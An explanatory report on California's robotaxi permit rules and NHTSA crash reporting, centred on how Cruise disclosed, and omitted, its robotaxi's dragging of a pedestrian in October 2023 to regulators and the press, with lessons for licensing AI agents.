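# Operator candor and robotaxi permits, and what they suggest for licensing AI agents

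## Who permits robotaxis in California and what companies must report

A robotaxi is a car that carries passengers with no human driver. To run a robotaxi business in California, a company needs permission from two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), and either can withdraw its permission. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information about a crash.

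Anyone who licenses autonomous systems has to decide how much weight to give a system's safety record and how much to give the honesty of its operator, the company that puts it into use and answers for it. These are separate questions, because an operator can report every fault in a car that drives badly or mislead a regulator about one that drives well. The same choice would arise in licensing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by acting on computers, accounts or services with little step-by-step human direction. California's robotaxi permits are a useful case because the state's agencies publish their rules and have applied them to several companies.

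Here, candor means telling a regulator all material facts promptly and without being asked, and correcting earlier statements that prove incomplete. A company can answer every question truthfully and still lack candor if it withholds a material fact that nobody knew to ask about. Trustworthiness is how far an operator's conduct justifies relying on its statements, whether or not regulators actually rely on them. Performance is how safely the vehicles behave on the road, which regulators judge from evidence such as crashes, traffic violations and cars stuck in traffic. Much of that evidence comes from the operators, so performance and candor are harder to separate in practice than these definitions suggest.

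### Two state permits and a federal investigator

The DMV decides whether a company may put autonomous vehicles on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which includes carrying passengers for a fee outside a testing program.

The CPUC decides whether a company may carry passengers. Companies may charge fares in its deployment programs but not in its pilot programs. To join the driverless deployment program, a company must hold a DMV deployment permit and submit a Passenger Safety Plan describing how it will protect riders in a car with no driver. The plan explains, for instance, how a passenger can reach the company during a ride or what happens if someone hostile approaches the car.

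Since the CPUC's permission depends on the DMV's, a DMV suspension can stop both. The CPUC explained in a footnote to its *Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC to Show Cause* (2023) that Cruise lost its authority to offer driverless passenger service when the DMV suspended its permit, and that the CPUC could still suspend or revoke its own permit even if the DMV lifted that suspension. The CPUC also requires companies in the driverless deployment program to send it every report that DMV regulations require, at the same time as they send it to the DMV. Its Rule 1.1 forbids anyone who does business with the CPUC to mislead it, and the CPUC interprets that rule as covering the omission of essential facts, even without intent to mislead.

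The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not grant or withdraw robotaxi permits. It collects crash reports, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls. Its findings can still affect a company's permission to operate in California, because the DMV may immediately suspend deployment of any vehicles under an open federal recall of their autonomous technology. The federal role may grow. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the Trump administration was working in July 2026 on new safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

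### The grounds for suspension in 2023

The rules for deployment permits that applied in 2023 appear in section 228.20 of the California Code of Regulations, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*. For some failings the DMV had to give 30 days' written notice. These included lapsed financial cover, misleading information in the permit application, and any breach of the deployment rules. For others it could suspend the permit at once, and two of these matter most here:

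- Under (b)(3), the misrepresentation ground, the DMV could act if the manufacturer had "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its autonomous technology.
- Under (b)(6), the performance ground, it could act if it determined, from the performance of the vehicles, that they were "not safe for the public's operation".

The DMV could suspend a permit "for any of the following reasons", so either a misstatement or dangerous cars was enough on its own. The wording of (b)(3) does not require intent or resulting harm. It does require that the company "misrepresented" something, though, and whether simply staying silent counts is less clear than it is under the CPUC's Rule 1.1.

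Section 227.42 of the California Code of Regulations governed testing permits, and the DMV also used it against Cruise. Paragraph (b)(5) covered any act or omission by the company or its staff that, in the DMV's view, made its testing "an unreasonable risk to the public". That is broad enough to cover both faulty software and a withheld fact, and according to the CPUC, the DMV treated Cruise's incomplete disclosure as a violation of this paragraph. Suspending a deployment permit was discretionary, but paragraph (c) made suspending a testing permit mandatory in an emergency. The DMV normally gave 15 days' notice, but it "shall immediately suspend or revoke" a testing permit when the safety of people on the road requires it.

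The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites all four of these provisions together. When an agency invokes two grounds that are each sufficient, readers cannot tell from the order alone whether it would have acted on just one.

### The federal crash-reporting clock

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, requires named companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human stays in charge. The reporting deadline runs from when the company has notice of a crash, which under the current definition includes unverified news stories and customer complaints.

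NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second amendment, which took effect on May 15, 2023, added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). That amendment governed reporting at the time of the Cruise crash. The third took effect on June 16, 2025. The second and third amendments compare as follows for robotaxis.

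| What happened | Rule in October 2023 | Rule since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within one day of notice; update on the tenth day | Report within five days of notice (for vulnerable road users, only if a vehicle struck them) |
| An air bag deployment or a tow-away, with none of the above | Report within five days | Report within five days |
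| Any other crash | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if there was lesser damage and the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved |
| New information about a serious crash | Update by the 15th of the next month for anything material | Update by the 15th of the next month, for nine listed fields only |
| No crashes or updates that month | Report confirming this | No report |

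The company must also write a narrative. The form's instruction, which NHTSA quoted in its *Consent Order* with Cruise, asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The narrative is still among the nine fields that a company must update. It is important because none of the other eight has an obvious place for what a car did after the impact.

NHTSA explained in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* that it dropped the one-day rule because the rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often came several days later. It estimated that the amended order would take companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Another reason bears directly on candor: in NHTSA's experience, most companies contact it of their own accord immediately after a particularly noteworthy crash. The agency therefore relaxed the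 rule partly because most companies were already doing more than it required. That reasoning has some merit, but a deadline exists largely for the companies that don't volunteer information, and Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* (2025) that the amendment did not meaningfully address underreporting.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs for three years from April 2025. It lets a company ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was inside the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA still receives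 the full text, so a company that makes this request is hiding facts only from the public.

### The August 2023 vote and the missing incident data

On August 10, 2023, less than two months before the Cruise crash, the CPUC voted to let Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The vote was 3–1, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Before the vote, both companies could already carry passengers for free without a safety driver anywhere in the city at any hour, but Cruise could charge for driverless rides only in limited areas between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and Waymo could charge only with a safety driver aboard (CPUC, 2023).

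San Francisco's transportation agencies had opposed both applications, and much of their case concerned information. The CPUC summarized the city's protest in *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request. According to the protest, people called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles, mostly Cruise's, between late May and the end of December 2022. The companies did not have to report such stops. The public could see only redacted versions of the operating data they gave the CPUC, because the companies had claimed confidentiality. The city wanted the CPUC to set measures of readiness for driverless service, publish the data, and expand the service in steps.

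CPUC staff declined to treat this as a proper protest because, under the agency's procedure, a protest may not reopen an earlier decision or rest purely on policy objections. They reviewed whether Cruise's application was complete and whether its Passenger Safety Plan was reasonable. Cruise argued that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for the DMV. Because the two agencies had separate powers, the CPUC decided on the expansion without making driving performance its test. Commissioner John Reynolds, who believed the technology could make roads safer, conceded that the CPUC still lacked the data to compare autonomous vehicles with human drivers.

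The city then asked for a stay and, in September, for a new hearing. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023) challenges the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which favored Waymo. It describes almost 600 incidents of street interference that the city logged between June 2022 and June 2023, and 55 written reports from fire department staff about driverless cars getting in the way of emergency work. Some cars had blocked fire stations or driven into emergency scenes. The companies did not have to report or track these events, so the city's figures came from what residents and city workers happened to notice. The figures may miss many incidents, and they cannot be used to calculate a rate.

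Not filing a report that nobody requires breaks no rule, and San Francisco was not the companies' regulator, so it would be wrong to call this concealment. Still, SFMTA noted that the city had asked repeatedly for fleet sizes and average retrieval times for stranded cars before Cruise and Waymo first disclosed them at a meeting on August 7, three days before the vote.

### What the DMV changed in 2026

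California has since filled part of that gap. The DMV put new rules out for comment in April 2025. It revised them twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), and announced their approval on April 28, 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes them. Car manufacturers must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one before they apply to deploy driverless vehicles. They must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicles and the operation are safe.

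The largest change in enforcement is the power to restrict a permit. The old section on deployment permits let the DMV suspend or revoke one. Section 228.22 of the adopted text, the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), also lets it reduce the size of a fleet, limit its area, road types or hours, or require a person in the car. The DMV can do this immediately if there is an "imminent hazard". To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data on how it has fixed the problem. Waymo's freeway driving came under a restriction in 2026. The DMV may also use restrictions against dishonesty, but they suit performance problems better. Keeping a car off roads it handles badly removes a danger, but shortening its hours does not make the company's reports more reliable.

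The DMV also rewrote its grounds for suspending permits, including the two it used against Cruise's deployment permit. Misrepresenting safety information remains a reason for immediate suspension. The DMV can now also suspend a permit on 30 days' notice for misleading information in "any other submission to the department", as well as in the application, or for failing to answer an information request on time. The performance ground for immediate suspension became harder to meet: the DMV must now find an imminent hazard, where before it had to find the vehicles "not safe". For lesser dangers, it can act on 30 days' notice if it finds an unreasonable risk, although that clause refers to testing despite appearing in the rules on deployment. On paper, at least, the DMV can now suspend a permit faster for a false statement about safety than for driving that is risky but not imminently hazardous.

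Reporting requirements also grew. Companies must send the DMV their full federal crash reports for crashes in California on the federal timetable, and must keep doing so under the June 2025 terms even if NHTSA rescinds its order. Every quarter they must report miles driven and, for driverless vehicles, each time a car became immobilized, which is close to what San Francisco asked for in 2023. From July 2026, a police officer who sees a robotaxi break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it urgent.

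After a crash, the DMV may also demand video and sensor data, but the recording every car must keep covers only the 30 seconds before a collision. To learn what the car did after the impact, the DMV depends on the company's written narrative and on requesting more information.

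## What Cruise told each regulator after the crash of October 2, 2023

The crash that led to Cruise's suspension took less than twelve seconds, and what happened after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian mattered most to regulators. At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against a "Do Not Walk" signal stopped in the road because of oncoming traffic. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph (7 mph according to the DMV), before stopping again. She survived with severe injuries.

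Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, explained the second movement in an analysis that Cruise (2024) published with a law firm's investigation of its disclosures. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so it recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over at the edge of the road. It was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this. Cruise called the resulting movement a pullover maneuver. It began less than a tenth of a second after the first stop, too soon for a remote operator to step in. It ended after 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.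 Otherwise the car might have kept moving for up to 100 feet to find a place to stop.

Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, is more critical of the car in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). He points out that it accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. He considers this inconsistent with California's rule on slowing for pedestrians in a crosswalk, but the rule also lets drivers protect them in other ways, so a breach isn't certain. The software lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. Koopman adds that the car could have avoided hitting her by braking the moment she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. That would have required an instant reaction, but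 braking even slightly earlier than it did would probably have reduced her injuries.

Koopman and Exponent agree about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have noticed an impact and not driven on without checking. The Nissan's driver caused the first collision and arguably the second, but the dragging was the robotaxi's failure. An agency deciding whether robotaxis were safe needed to know about the dragging.

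### The investigation and its limits

Most of what outsiders know about Cruise's internal discussions comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, dated January 24, 2024. The firm's clients were Cruise and companies belonging to General Motors (GM), which owned about 79 percent of Cruise's holding company. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and Slack messages, and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. It interviewed no regulators, so its accounts of the meetings rest on Cruise's documents and the memories of Cruise's staff, apart from what the agencies had already put in writing. The review did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars, and the firm was still reviewing documents when it reported.

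In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes about automated driving, points out gaps in Quinn's report. The report quotes Cruise's internal conversations at length but almost nothing from GM, even though it credits GM with urging Cruise to correct its account to NHTSA. Smith also notes that investigators could not reach some witnesses because Cruise had laid off nearly a quarter of its employees. Cruise redacted Exponent's analysis so heavily that readers cannot tell how many cameras the car had. Smith thought that hiding more information looked especially bad for a company in trouble over disclosure.

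Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, advises readers to presume that a law firm paid by Cruise would resolve ambiguities in Cruise's favor, but he considers the basic facts accurate enough to learn from. That seems right, because the most damaging evidence is Cruise employees' own messages, and a firm working for Cruise had no reason to make them look worse than they were. The firm's ties to Cruise matter more where it had to choose between conflicting memories, as it did over the DMV briefing.

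### What Cruise knew before the briefings

Cruise contractors saw evidence of the dragging on the night of the crash. One whom Cruise sent to the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, and saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi had finally stopped. Cruise told the contractor to bring in the phone instead of posting the images on the usual Slack channel, which the contractor thought was to protect the woman's privacy. The images were in an internal database by 2:23 a.m. Remote operators in Arizona, also contractors, had connected to the car within seconds of the crash. According to a Cruise employee's later notes, one of them could see and hear "the bumps" and another saw that the car was already pulling over.

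Cruise does not appear to have asked the remote operators what they saw until October 10. Quinn Emanuel learned of the operators only after the layoffs, and one declined an interview while the other did not reply. The firm found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging on the night of the crash, but Koopman observes that this finding does not cover contractors. The company's agents had the information, and the company had no working way to collect it from them.

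Meanwhile, Cruise's staff had gathered in an online "war room" to work out what had happened and what to do next, but their attention soon shifted to the news coverage. Early articles blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video proving that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and its executives were determined to make that known. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". The video ended before the dragging, and the statement Cruise published about the crash at 12:53 a.m. also omitted it. According to Quinn Emanuel, the people who wrote the statement did not yet know about the dragging.

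At 3:45 a.m., after looking at data from the remote assistance center, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, wrote in the war room's Slack channel that the car had stopped next to the other vehicle and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. The channel had 77 employees in it at the time. A colleague asked if the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, and Wood answered, "I believe so."

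More than 100 people joined a crisis management meeting at 6:00 a.m., where staff discussed the movement. At 6:25 the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six other senior leaders about it, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. Vogt replied by suggesting that they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position. At 6:28 a link to the Full Video, Cruise's 45-second recording from nine cameras, appeared in the war room. The video showed the dragging. It had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system alerted nobody until it had processed all the other data from the car. The senior leadership team discussed the dragging at 6:45. The two meetings drew a total of 109 employees, plus others in five conference rooms.

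Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging and had a recording of it more than three hours before they first briefed a public official. They still had to decide how to tell people.

Earlier in the night, before he knew of the dragging, David Estrada, the head of government affairs, had wanted to open the briefings with a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman, to "establish clear fault of human driver". Two colleagues pushed to show the robotaxi's impact as well. When six employees met at 9:05 a.m. to prepare for NHTSA, they chose the Full Video over the 14-second video because they did not want to "be accused of hiding the ball". According to notes of that meeting, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said that Cruise would need to explain it.

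Despite this, nobody was assigned to bring it up. Wood would play the Full Video, which would "speak for itself", and the team would answer any questions. Staff told Quinn Emanuel that this was Cruise's usual practice. It was a fragile way to disclose a serious injury, because it worked only if the connection held, officials kept watching after seeing a woman struck by two cars, and they noticed what was happening in one of nine small pictures. It also left Cruise free to say nothing if any of that failed.

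### Five briefings in one day

Cruise contacted five sets of officials on October 3, and Koopman counts this promptness among the things that went right. Quinn Emanuel's account shows that what the officials learned varied a great deal.

| Officials | The Full Video | The dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's Office, 10:05 a.m. | Played twice, with connection problems | Nobody discussed it |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Cut out; Cruise sent a copy at 1:40 p.m. | Nobody discussed it |
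| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed; Cruise uploaded a copy on October 13 | Nobody discussed it |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Not shown; Cruise sent a copy on October 19 | Cruise did not mention it |
| City transportation, police and fire agencies, 3:30 p.m. | Played without problems, up to half a dozen times | Officials asked, and Cruise confirmed it |

**The Mayor's Office.** Wood and Prashanthi Raman, the vice president of global government affairs, briefed the mayor's transportation adviser by video. (Quinn Emanuel's report also gives the time as 9:05, but Wood was then preparing for NHTSA.) Raman said she did not yet know about the dragging. She noticed during the video that the car moved again, and thought the adviser had noticed too, but neither asked about it. Wood, who had told the company about it more than six hours earlier, did not mention it.

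**NHTSA.** When Cruise offered a briefing, the federal agency replied by asking how the car had moved before the incident "and following impact", and whether the car or its remote operators could tell that someone was trapped underneath. Cruise's staff later argued that NHTSA could have asked more questions, but given that email, it is hard to see why Cruise needed another question before describing the pullover maneuver.

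Six people from each side attended. Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video, and at least two participants remembered that he paused it after the initial impact to take questions and never restarted it. A regulator asked if remote assistance could detect a trapped pedestrian, and Wood said yes. He also said, or agreed with a regulator who said, that moving with a pedestrian underneath was "the last thing you would want to do", a remark that worried Cruise's lawyers three weeks later. He probably meant keeping the car still while firefighters freed the woman. But without being told otherwise, the regulators could easily have concluded that the car had never moved.

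Cruise's team knew that NHTSA had not seen the dragging. Another Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague afterward that the video had "cut out before the vehicle started moving again" and predicted that the agency would have questions once it received the full video. Cruise sent it that afternoon, within three hours of the meeting, without a note about what it showed. A NHTSA official later told Cruise that the agency learned of the dragging from that video.

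**The DMV.** At 8:28 a.m. Estrada emailed the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, a summary of the crash that did not mention the dragging. Estrada had missed both morning meetings, but he was in the Slack channel where Wood and another engineer had described it. Gordon then met with Estrada and the chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, at Cruise's offices, while six Cruise employees and eight officials from the DMV and Highway Patrol took part remotely. Wood and Fenrick, who knew about the dragging, were on the call. Bleich says he did not know about it before the meeting and did not learn of it there.

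Wood and Raman recalled that Wood had said the car went into a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. An expert might infer from the term that the car had tried to pull over, but nobody could infer that a person was underneath. The notes of the meeting do not include this statement, so Wood may not have made it.

Two people told Quinn Emanuel that a colleague was relieved after the meeting. One said that someone who had attended had remarked that the car had moved and "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask". The other remembered hearing that the colleague had talked of dodging a bullet. Both accounts are secondhand, but they agree with each other and with a text message a third employee sent in November.

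**The CPUC.** Jose Alvarado, Cruise's main contact with the agency, phoned CPUC analyst Ashlyn Kong and followed talking points that left out the dragging. In the CPUC's *Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC to Show Cause*, Kong recalls that Alvarado said only that the car had stopped immediately on impact and contacted remote assistance. If so, his account was misleading as well as incomplete, because Cruise had known since the early morning that the car moved again after stopping.

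Alvarado and Kong also disagree about the video. Alvarado says he offered to play the Full Video, warned that it was hard to watch, and was turned down. Kong said in a sworn declaration that Alvarado neither showed nor offered any footage. Quinn Emanuel found two internal messages that support Alvarado. On October 10, two weeks before the DMV suspended Cruise, Raman wrote that Cruise had offered the video and the analyst had not asked to see it. On the morning of October 24, Alvarado told Raman the same thing. The first message is the better evidence because Cruise had no dispute with the CPUC at the time. But Raman was not reported to be on the call, so both messages may rest on Alvarado's account. The record doesn't settle whether Alvarado offered the video, but even if he did, offering to show a distressing video was a poor substitute for describing what it showed.

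**The city agencies.** The connection was working by mid-afternoon, and four officials from the SFMTA (San Francisco's transportation agency), the police and the fire department watched the Full Video. A fire official asked if the car had stopped and then moved again, and asked to see the video again. Another asked if the car was moving "with the woman underneath it". Cruise's staff said yes, and Wood explained the pullover maneuver. Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting had not seen the video before, and one of them compared the moment when the car started moving again to a "jolt of lightning".

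Cruise's government affairs team saw the SFMTA as an adversary and worried about leaks. Yet the city agencies, which had no power over robotaxi permits, got a fuller account than any of the three agencies that regulated Cruise. They had to ask for it, because Cruise did not volunteer the dragging to them either. Their meeting is the best test of Cruise's plan to let the video "speak for itself". When the video played properly, outsiders saw the movement and asked about it at once, so it is unlikely that DMV officials watched the same footage from start to finish and missed it.

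### Which video the DMV saw

The DMV says the footage ended when the robotaxi first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who attended say Wood played the Full Video, although some could not recall whether the DMV had been able to see the dragging. One employee shared the DMV's recollection. The meeting agenda linked to a 12-second clip, not the Full Video. Wood's computer held several versions, and Cruise's forensic review did not determine which one he had played. Wood found only the Full Video in his video player's history, but he was not sure he had used that player during the meeting.

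Quinn Emanuel concluded that the weight of the evidence points to the Full Video, and that connection problems probably kept the regulators from seeing the dragging. The DMV's description of footage that ended with the robotaxi's first stop gives that some support. The 12-second clip doesn't fit the description because it ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. A Full Video that froze would fit, and the 14-second video might. If the Full Video did freeze, both accounts may be honest, with Cruise remembering the file that Wood opened and the DMV remembering what appeared on its screens.

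Quinn Emanuel said the debate was irrelevant because Cruise indisputably never described the dragging to the DMV in words. Cruise's staff knew that the transmission was faulty, whichever file Wood opened. Wood apologized to Raman for it on Slack as soon as the meeting ended.

Cruise also had a clear chance to correct the record with regulators that day. Its engineers presented a chart of the car's movements to the crisis team at 12:05 p.m. and to senior leaders at 12:40 p.m., and told both groups that the car had dragged the woman. Vogt reportedly said it was good that the car had stopped after 20 feet. The engineers asked whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it had a fix. Vogt and West decided against it, citing the fleet's overall safety record. Nobody contacted NHTSA or the DMV to make sure they had understood. That evening the company closed the war room, and the crisis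 team did not meet about the crash again.

Koopman attributes this to a common industry attitude that a company need not volunteer what regulators have not explicitly asked for. Eric Danko, Cruise's senior director of federal affairs and a member of its NHTSA team, made a similar argument to Quinn Emanuel. He said he stood by how Cruise had handled the meeting because the agency could have asked questions and Cruise had gone beyond what the rules required.

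### The crash reports to NHTSA

NHTSA's rules required a written account of the crash and what followed. Cruise filed its one-day report at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending NHTSA the Full Video. The report's narrative ended with the collision. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted it and sent it to Fenrick and the communications director for approval. During editing, Cruise changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting", and nobody discussed adding the pullover maneuver.

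Quinn Emanuel blames a lack of legal oversight. Koopman points out that Quinn Emanuel's own evidence shows two senior people approved the text. One of them, Fenrick, had identified the movement as the biggest issue only hours before. A Cruise lawyer later drafted an explanation for staff, which said that the report was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had happened and that the agency already had the video. But the form asked for a description, and Cruise's was incomplete, even though NHTSA could have learned of the dragging that same afternoon from the video, which was sent separately.

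Cruise filed the ten-day report on October 11, according to NHTSA (Quinn Emanuel's text gives October 10). The report repeated the original narrative and said there were no updates. The same paralegal had asked colleagues on Slack for updates on the incident, especially the pedestrian's condition. One replied that unfortunately there were none, meaning that there was no news of her health. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident, checked the internal database and filed the report. Cruise's procedures required no further approval if nothing had changed. By then *Forbes* had published a story about the dragging.

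On October 12 NHTSA told Cruise that it intended to investigate this crash and three other incidents involving pedestrians. Cruise's team prepared to say that they were confused, since NHTSA had raised no remaining concerns after the briefing, and to question the agency's motives. In a meeting the next day, the NHTSA official said that the later part of the video had concerned many people at the agency, and that on October 3 Cruise had not disclosed the movement. Cruise still did not correct its reports for another three weeks.

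Cruise corrected its report on November 3, after the DMV had suspended the company's permits. The updated report said that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward". NHTSA confirms that this was the first of Cruise's reports to describe the dragging. GM had pressed for the correction, and Bleich, who had not reviewed the earlier reports, told staff that the most important thing was to be "complete and accurate". One Cruise lawyer still thought the addition was unnecessary because a forthcoming recall report would contain the same information.

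### The DMV waits for the recording

NHTSA had the Full Video within hours, but the DMV waited ten days for it. In a letter on October 10, the DMV requested more footage, from all nine cameras, running from a minute before the impact until police told remote assistance to disable the car. It set a deadline of midnight. Cruise's lawyers and government affairs staff debated on Slack what to hand over and when, and let the deadline pass. At a meeting on other business on October 11, the request came up briefly, and Cruise "did not commit to anything", in one employee's words. The DMV sent a link for uploading the file, and Cruise answered that it would rather show the video first.

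On October 13, Cruise showed a nine-minute, two-part compilation from six cameras. It covered the longer period that the DMV had asked for but left out the lower front views, which most clearly showed the impact and the pullover maneuver. The officials were suspicious. One asked if Cruise had skipped something. Another, according to Quinn Emanuel, objected that this was "not the video we saw" and asked where the nine-camera version was. Cruise uploaded the Full Video at 12:19 p.m. that day.

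That question shows that the officials remembered a different recording and wanted to compare the two. It doesn't prove that the DMV had seen the Full Video on October 3, because the shorter clips also came from nine cameras.

On October 16, five Cruise employees met nine DMV and Highway Patrol officials about other matters. The officials were angry and said that Cruise had not shown them the whole video on October 3. One DMV representative said that Cruise had "misled" them, and someone from the Highway Patrol argued that the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer information without waiting for questions. Raman insisted that the officials had seen the full video, and said she would treat their comments as feedback. Two Cruise employees agreed in messages during the meeting that Cruise had shown it and that the officials "did not notice".

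Raman and Alvarado spent the evening on the phone. Alvarado reported that a DMV official now believed him about the video but still objected that Cruise had not gone over its ending in detail. A Highway Patrol official told Raman that the officials felt "punked". In a message to colleagues, Raman said she thought she had repaired the relationship. She concluded that regulators "rely on us a lot more than we anticipate" and that the trust between them was fragile. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits eight days later.

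Smith objects to this way of talking about trust. After the crash, Cruise and newspapers repeating its language described the task as rebuilding or regaining trust. Smith replies that this confuses perception with behavior, because being trusted differs from being trustworthy, and that the right question is what Cruise must do to earn trust. The distinction fits Raman's message. She was describing how the officials felt about Cruise, but their complaint was about how Cruise had behaved, and a friendly phone call could change only their feelings. Her observation about how heavily regulators relied on Cruise was a reason to have told them everything on October 3.

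### What Cruise told reporters

There is much less dispute about what Cruise told the press. Cruise showed reporters a 21-second video that stopped when the robotaxi reached the woman, and it used screen-sharing so that they could not keep a copy. It also gave them a background statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". Staff had drafted that line shortly after midnight, before they knew it was wrong.

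By the 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting, Cruise's leaders knew that a line in their public statement was false. Vogt and the vice president for communications, Aaron McLear, discussed correcting the statement and decided to leave it alone. One participant explained that Cruise would "lose credibility" by editing it. An employee later described the mood as not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept showing the short video and giving out the false line well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it. Cruise did not drop the line until October 13, when a lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

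McLear reasoned that Cruise had told its regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The briefings show that it had not told the regulators everything. As for the press, Smith argues that Cruise had already given them a statement, and that leaving it uncorrected turned it into a lie by omission. He considers this the undeniably egregious part of the affair and believes that it became intentional at some point. Quinn Emanuel uses milder language, but its evidence supports him here more clearly than it would support a similar charge about Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise's leaders knew that the statement was incomplete, discussed correcting it and chose not to.

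Cruise had a second chance to disclose the dragging on October 5, when a *Forbes* reporter who had heard about it from Aaron Peskin, the president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, asked to see the video. Cruise decided not to respond because it feared another round of coverage, and it stopped showing the video to reporters. *Forbes* published the story the next day and attributed the information to a local politician.

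On October 24, minutes after the DMV announced the suspension, Cruise published a blog post acknowledging that its car had pulled the woman forward about 20 feet. The post also said that Cruise had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the CPUC and NHTSA shortly after the incident, "including the full video". The CPUC called this misleading, because it had waited 15 days for a full account. Cruise's own messages support the CPUC's objection. Less than an hour before the post went up, Raman asked Alvarado whether Cruise had shared the video with the CPUC. "No, we didn't share," Alvarado replied, "but we did offer."

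## The suspension of Cruise and the penalties that followed

The DMV emailed Cruise its decision and made it public at 10:28 a.m. on October 24, 2023. Cruise had less than a day's warning. On October 23, Raman asked a political consultant why the DMV had gone quiet about Cruise's request to expand its San Francisco fleet. The consultant reported hearing from an official in the Governor's Office that the DMV was "pissed" and considering revocation. The next morning Vogt joined a call with the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, which he later described as a "Hail Mary". He asked if the agency really wanted to suspend a permit over an accident that began with a human driver. According to Quinn Emanuel, Gordon replied that the officials at the October 3 briefing did not remember seeing the Full Video. The DMV acted on both the crash and the briefing.

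### The DMV's reasoning

The California DMV suspended two Cruise permits, one for deployment and one for driverless testing. Its *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives the reasons for suspending the deployment permit.

On the performance ground, the DMV reasoned that the pullover maneuver had increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian and might have caused some. It concluded that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" in such incidents. This wording is cautious, given that the rule requires the DMV to determine that vehicles are "not safe". The DMV also relied on a single crash, citing no crash rates and none of Cruise's earlier trouble in San Francisco. One crash would be weak evidence about a human driver's general ability, but it can be much stronger evidence about a fleet whose cars share their software.

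The DMV based the misrepresentation ground on its finding that Cruise "failed to disclose" the pullover maneuver at the briefing. It did not accuse Cruise of saying anything false. The DMV therefore read "misrepresented" in its regulation as covering omissions, at least when a company describes a crash and leaves out the worst part.

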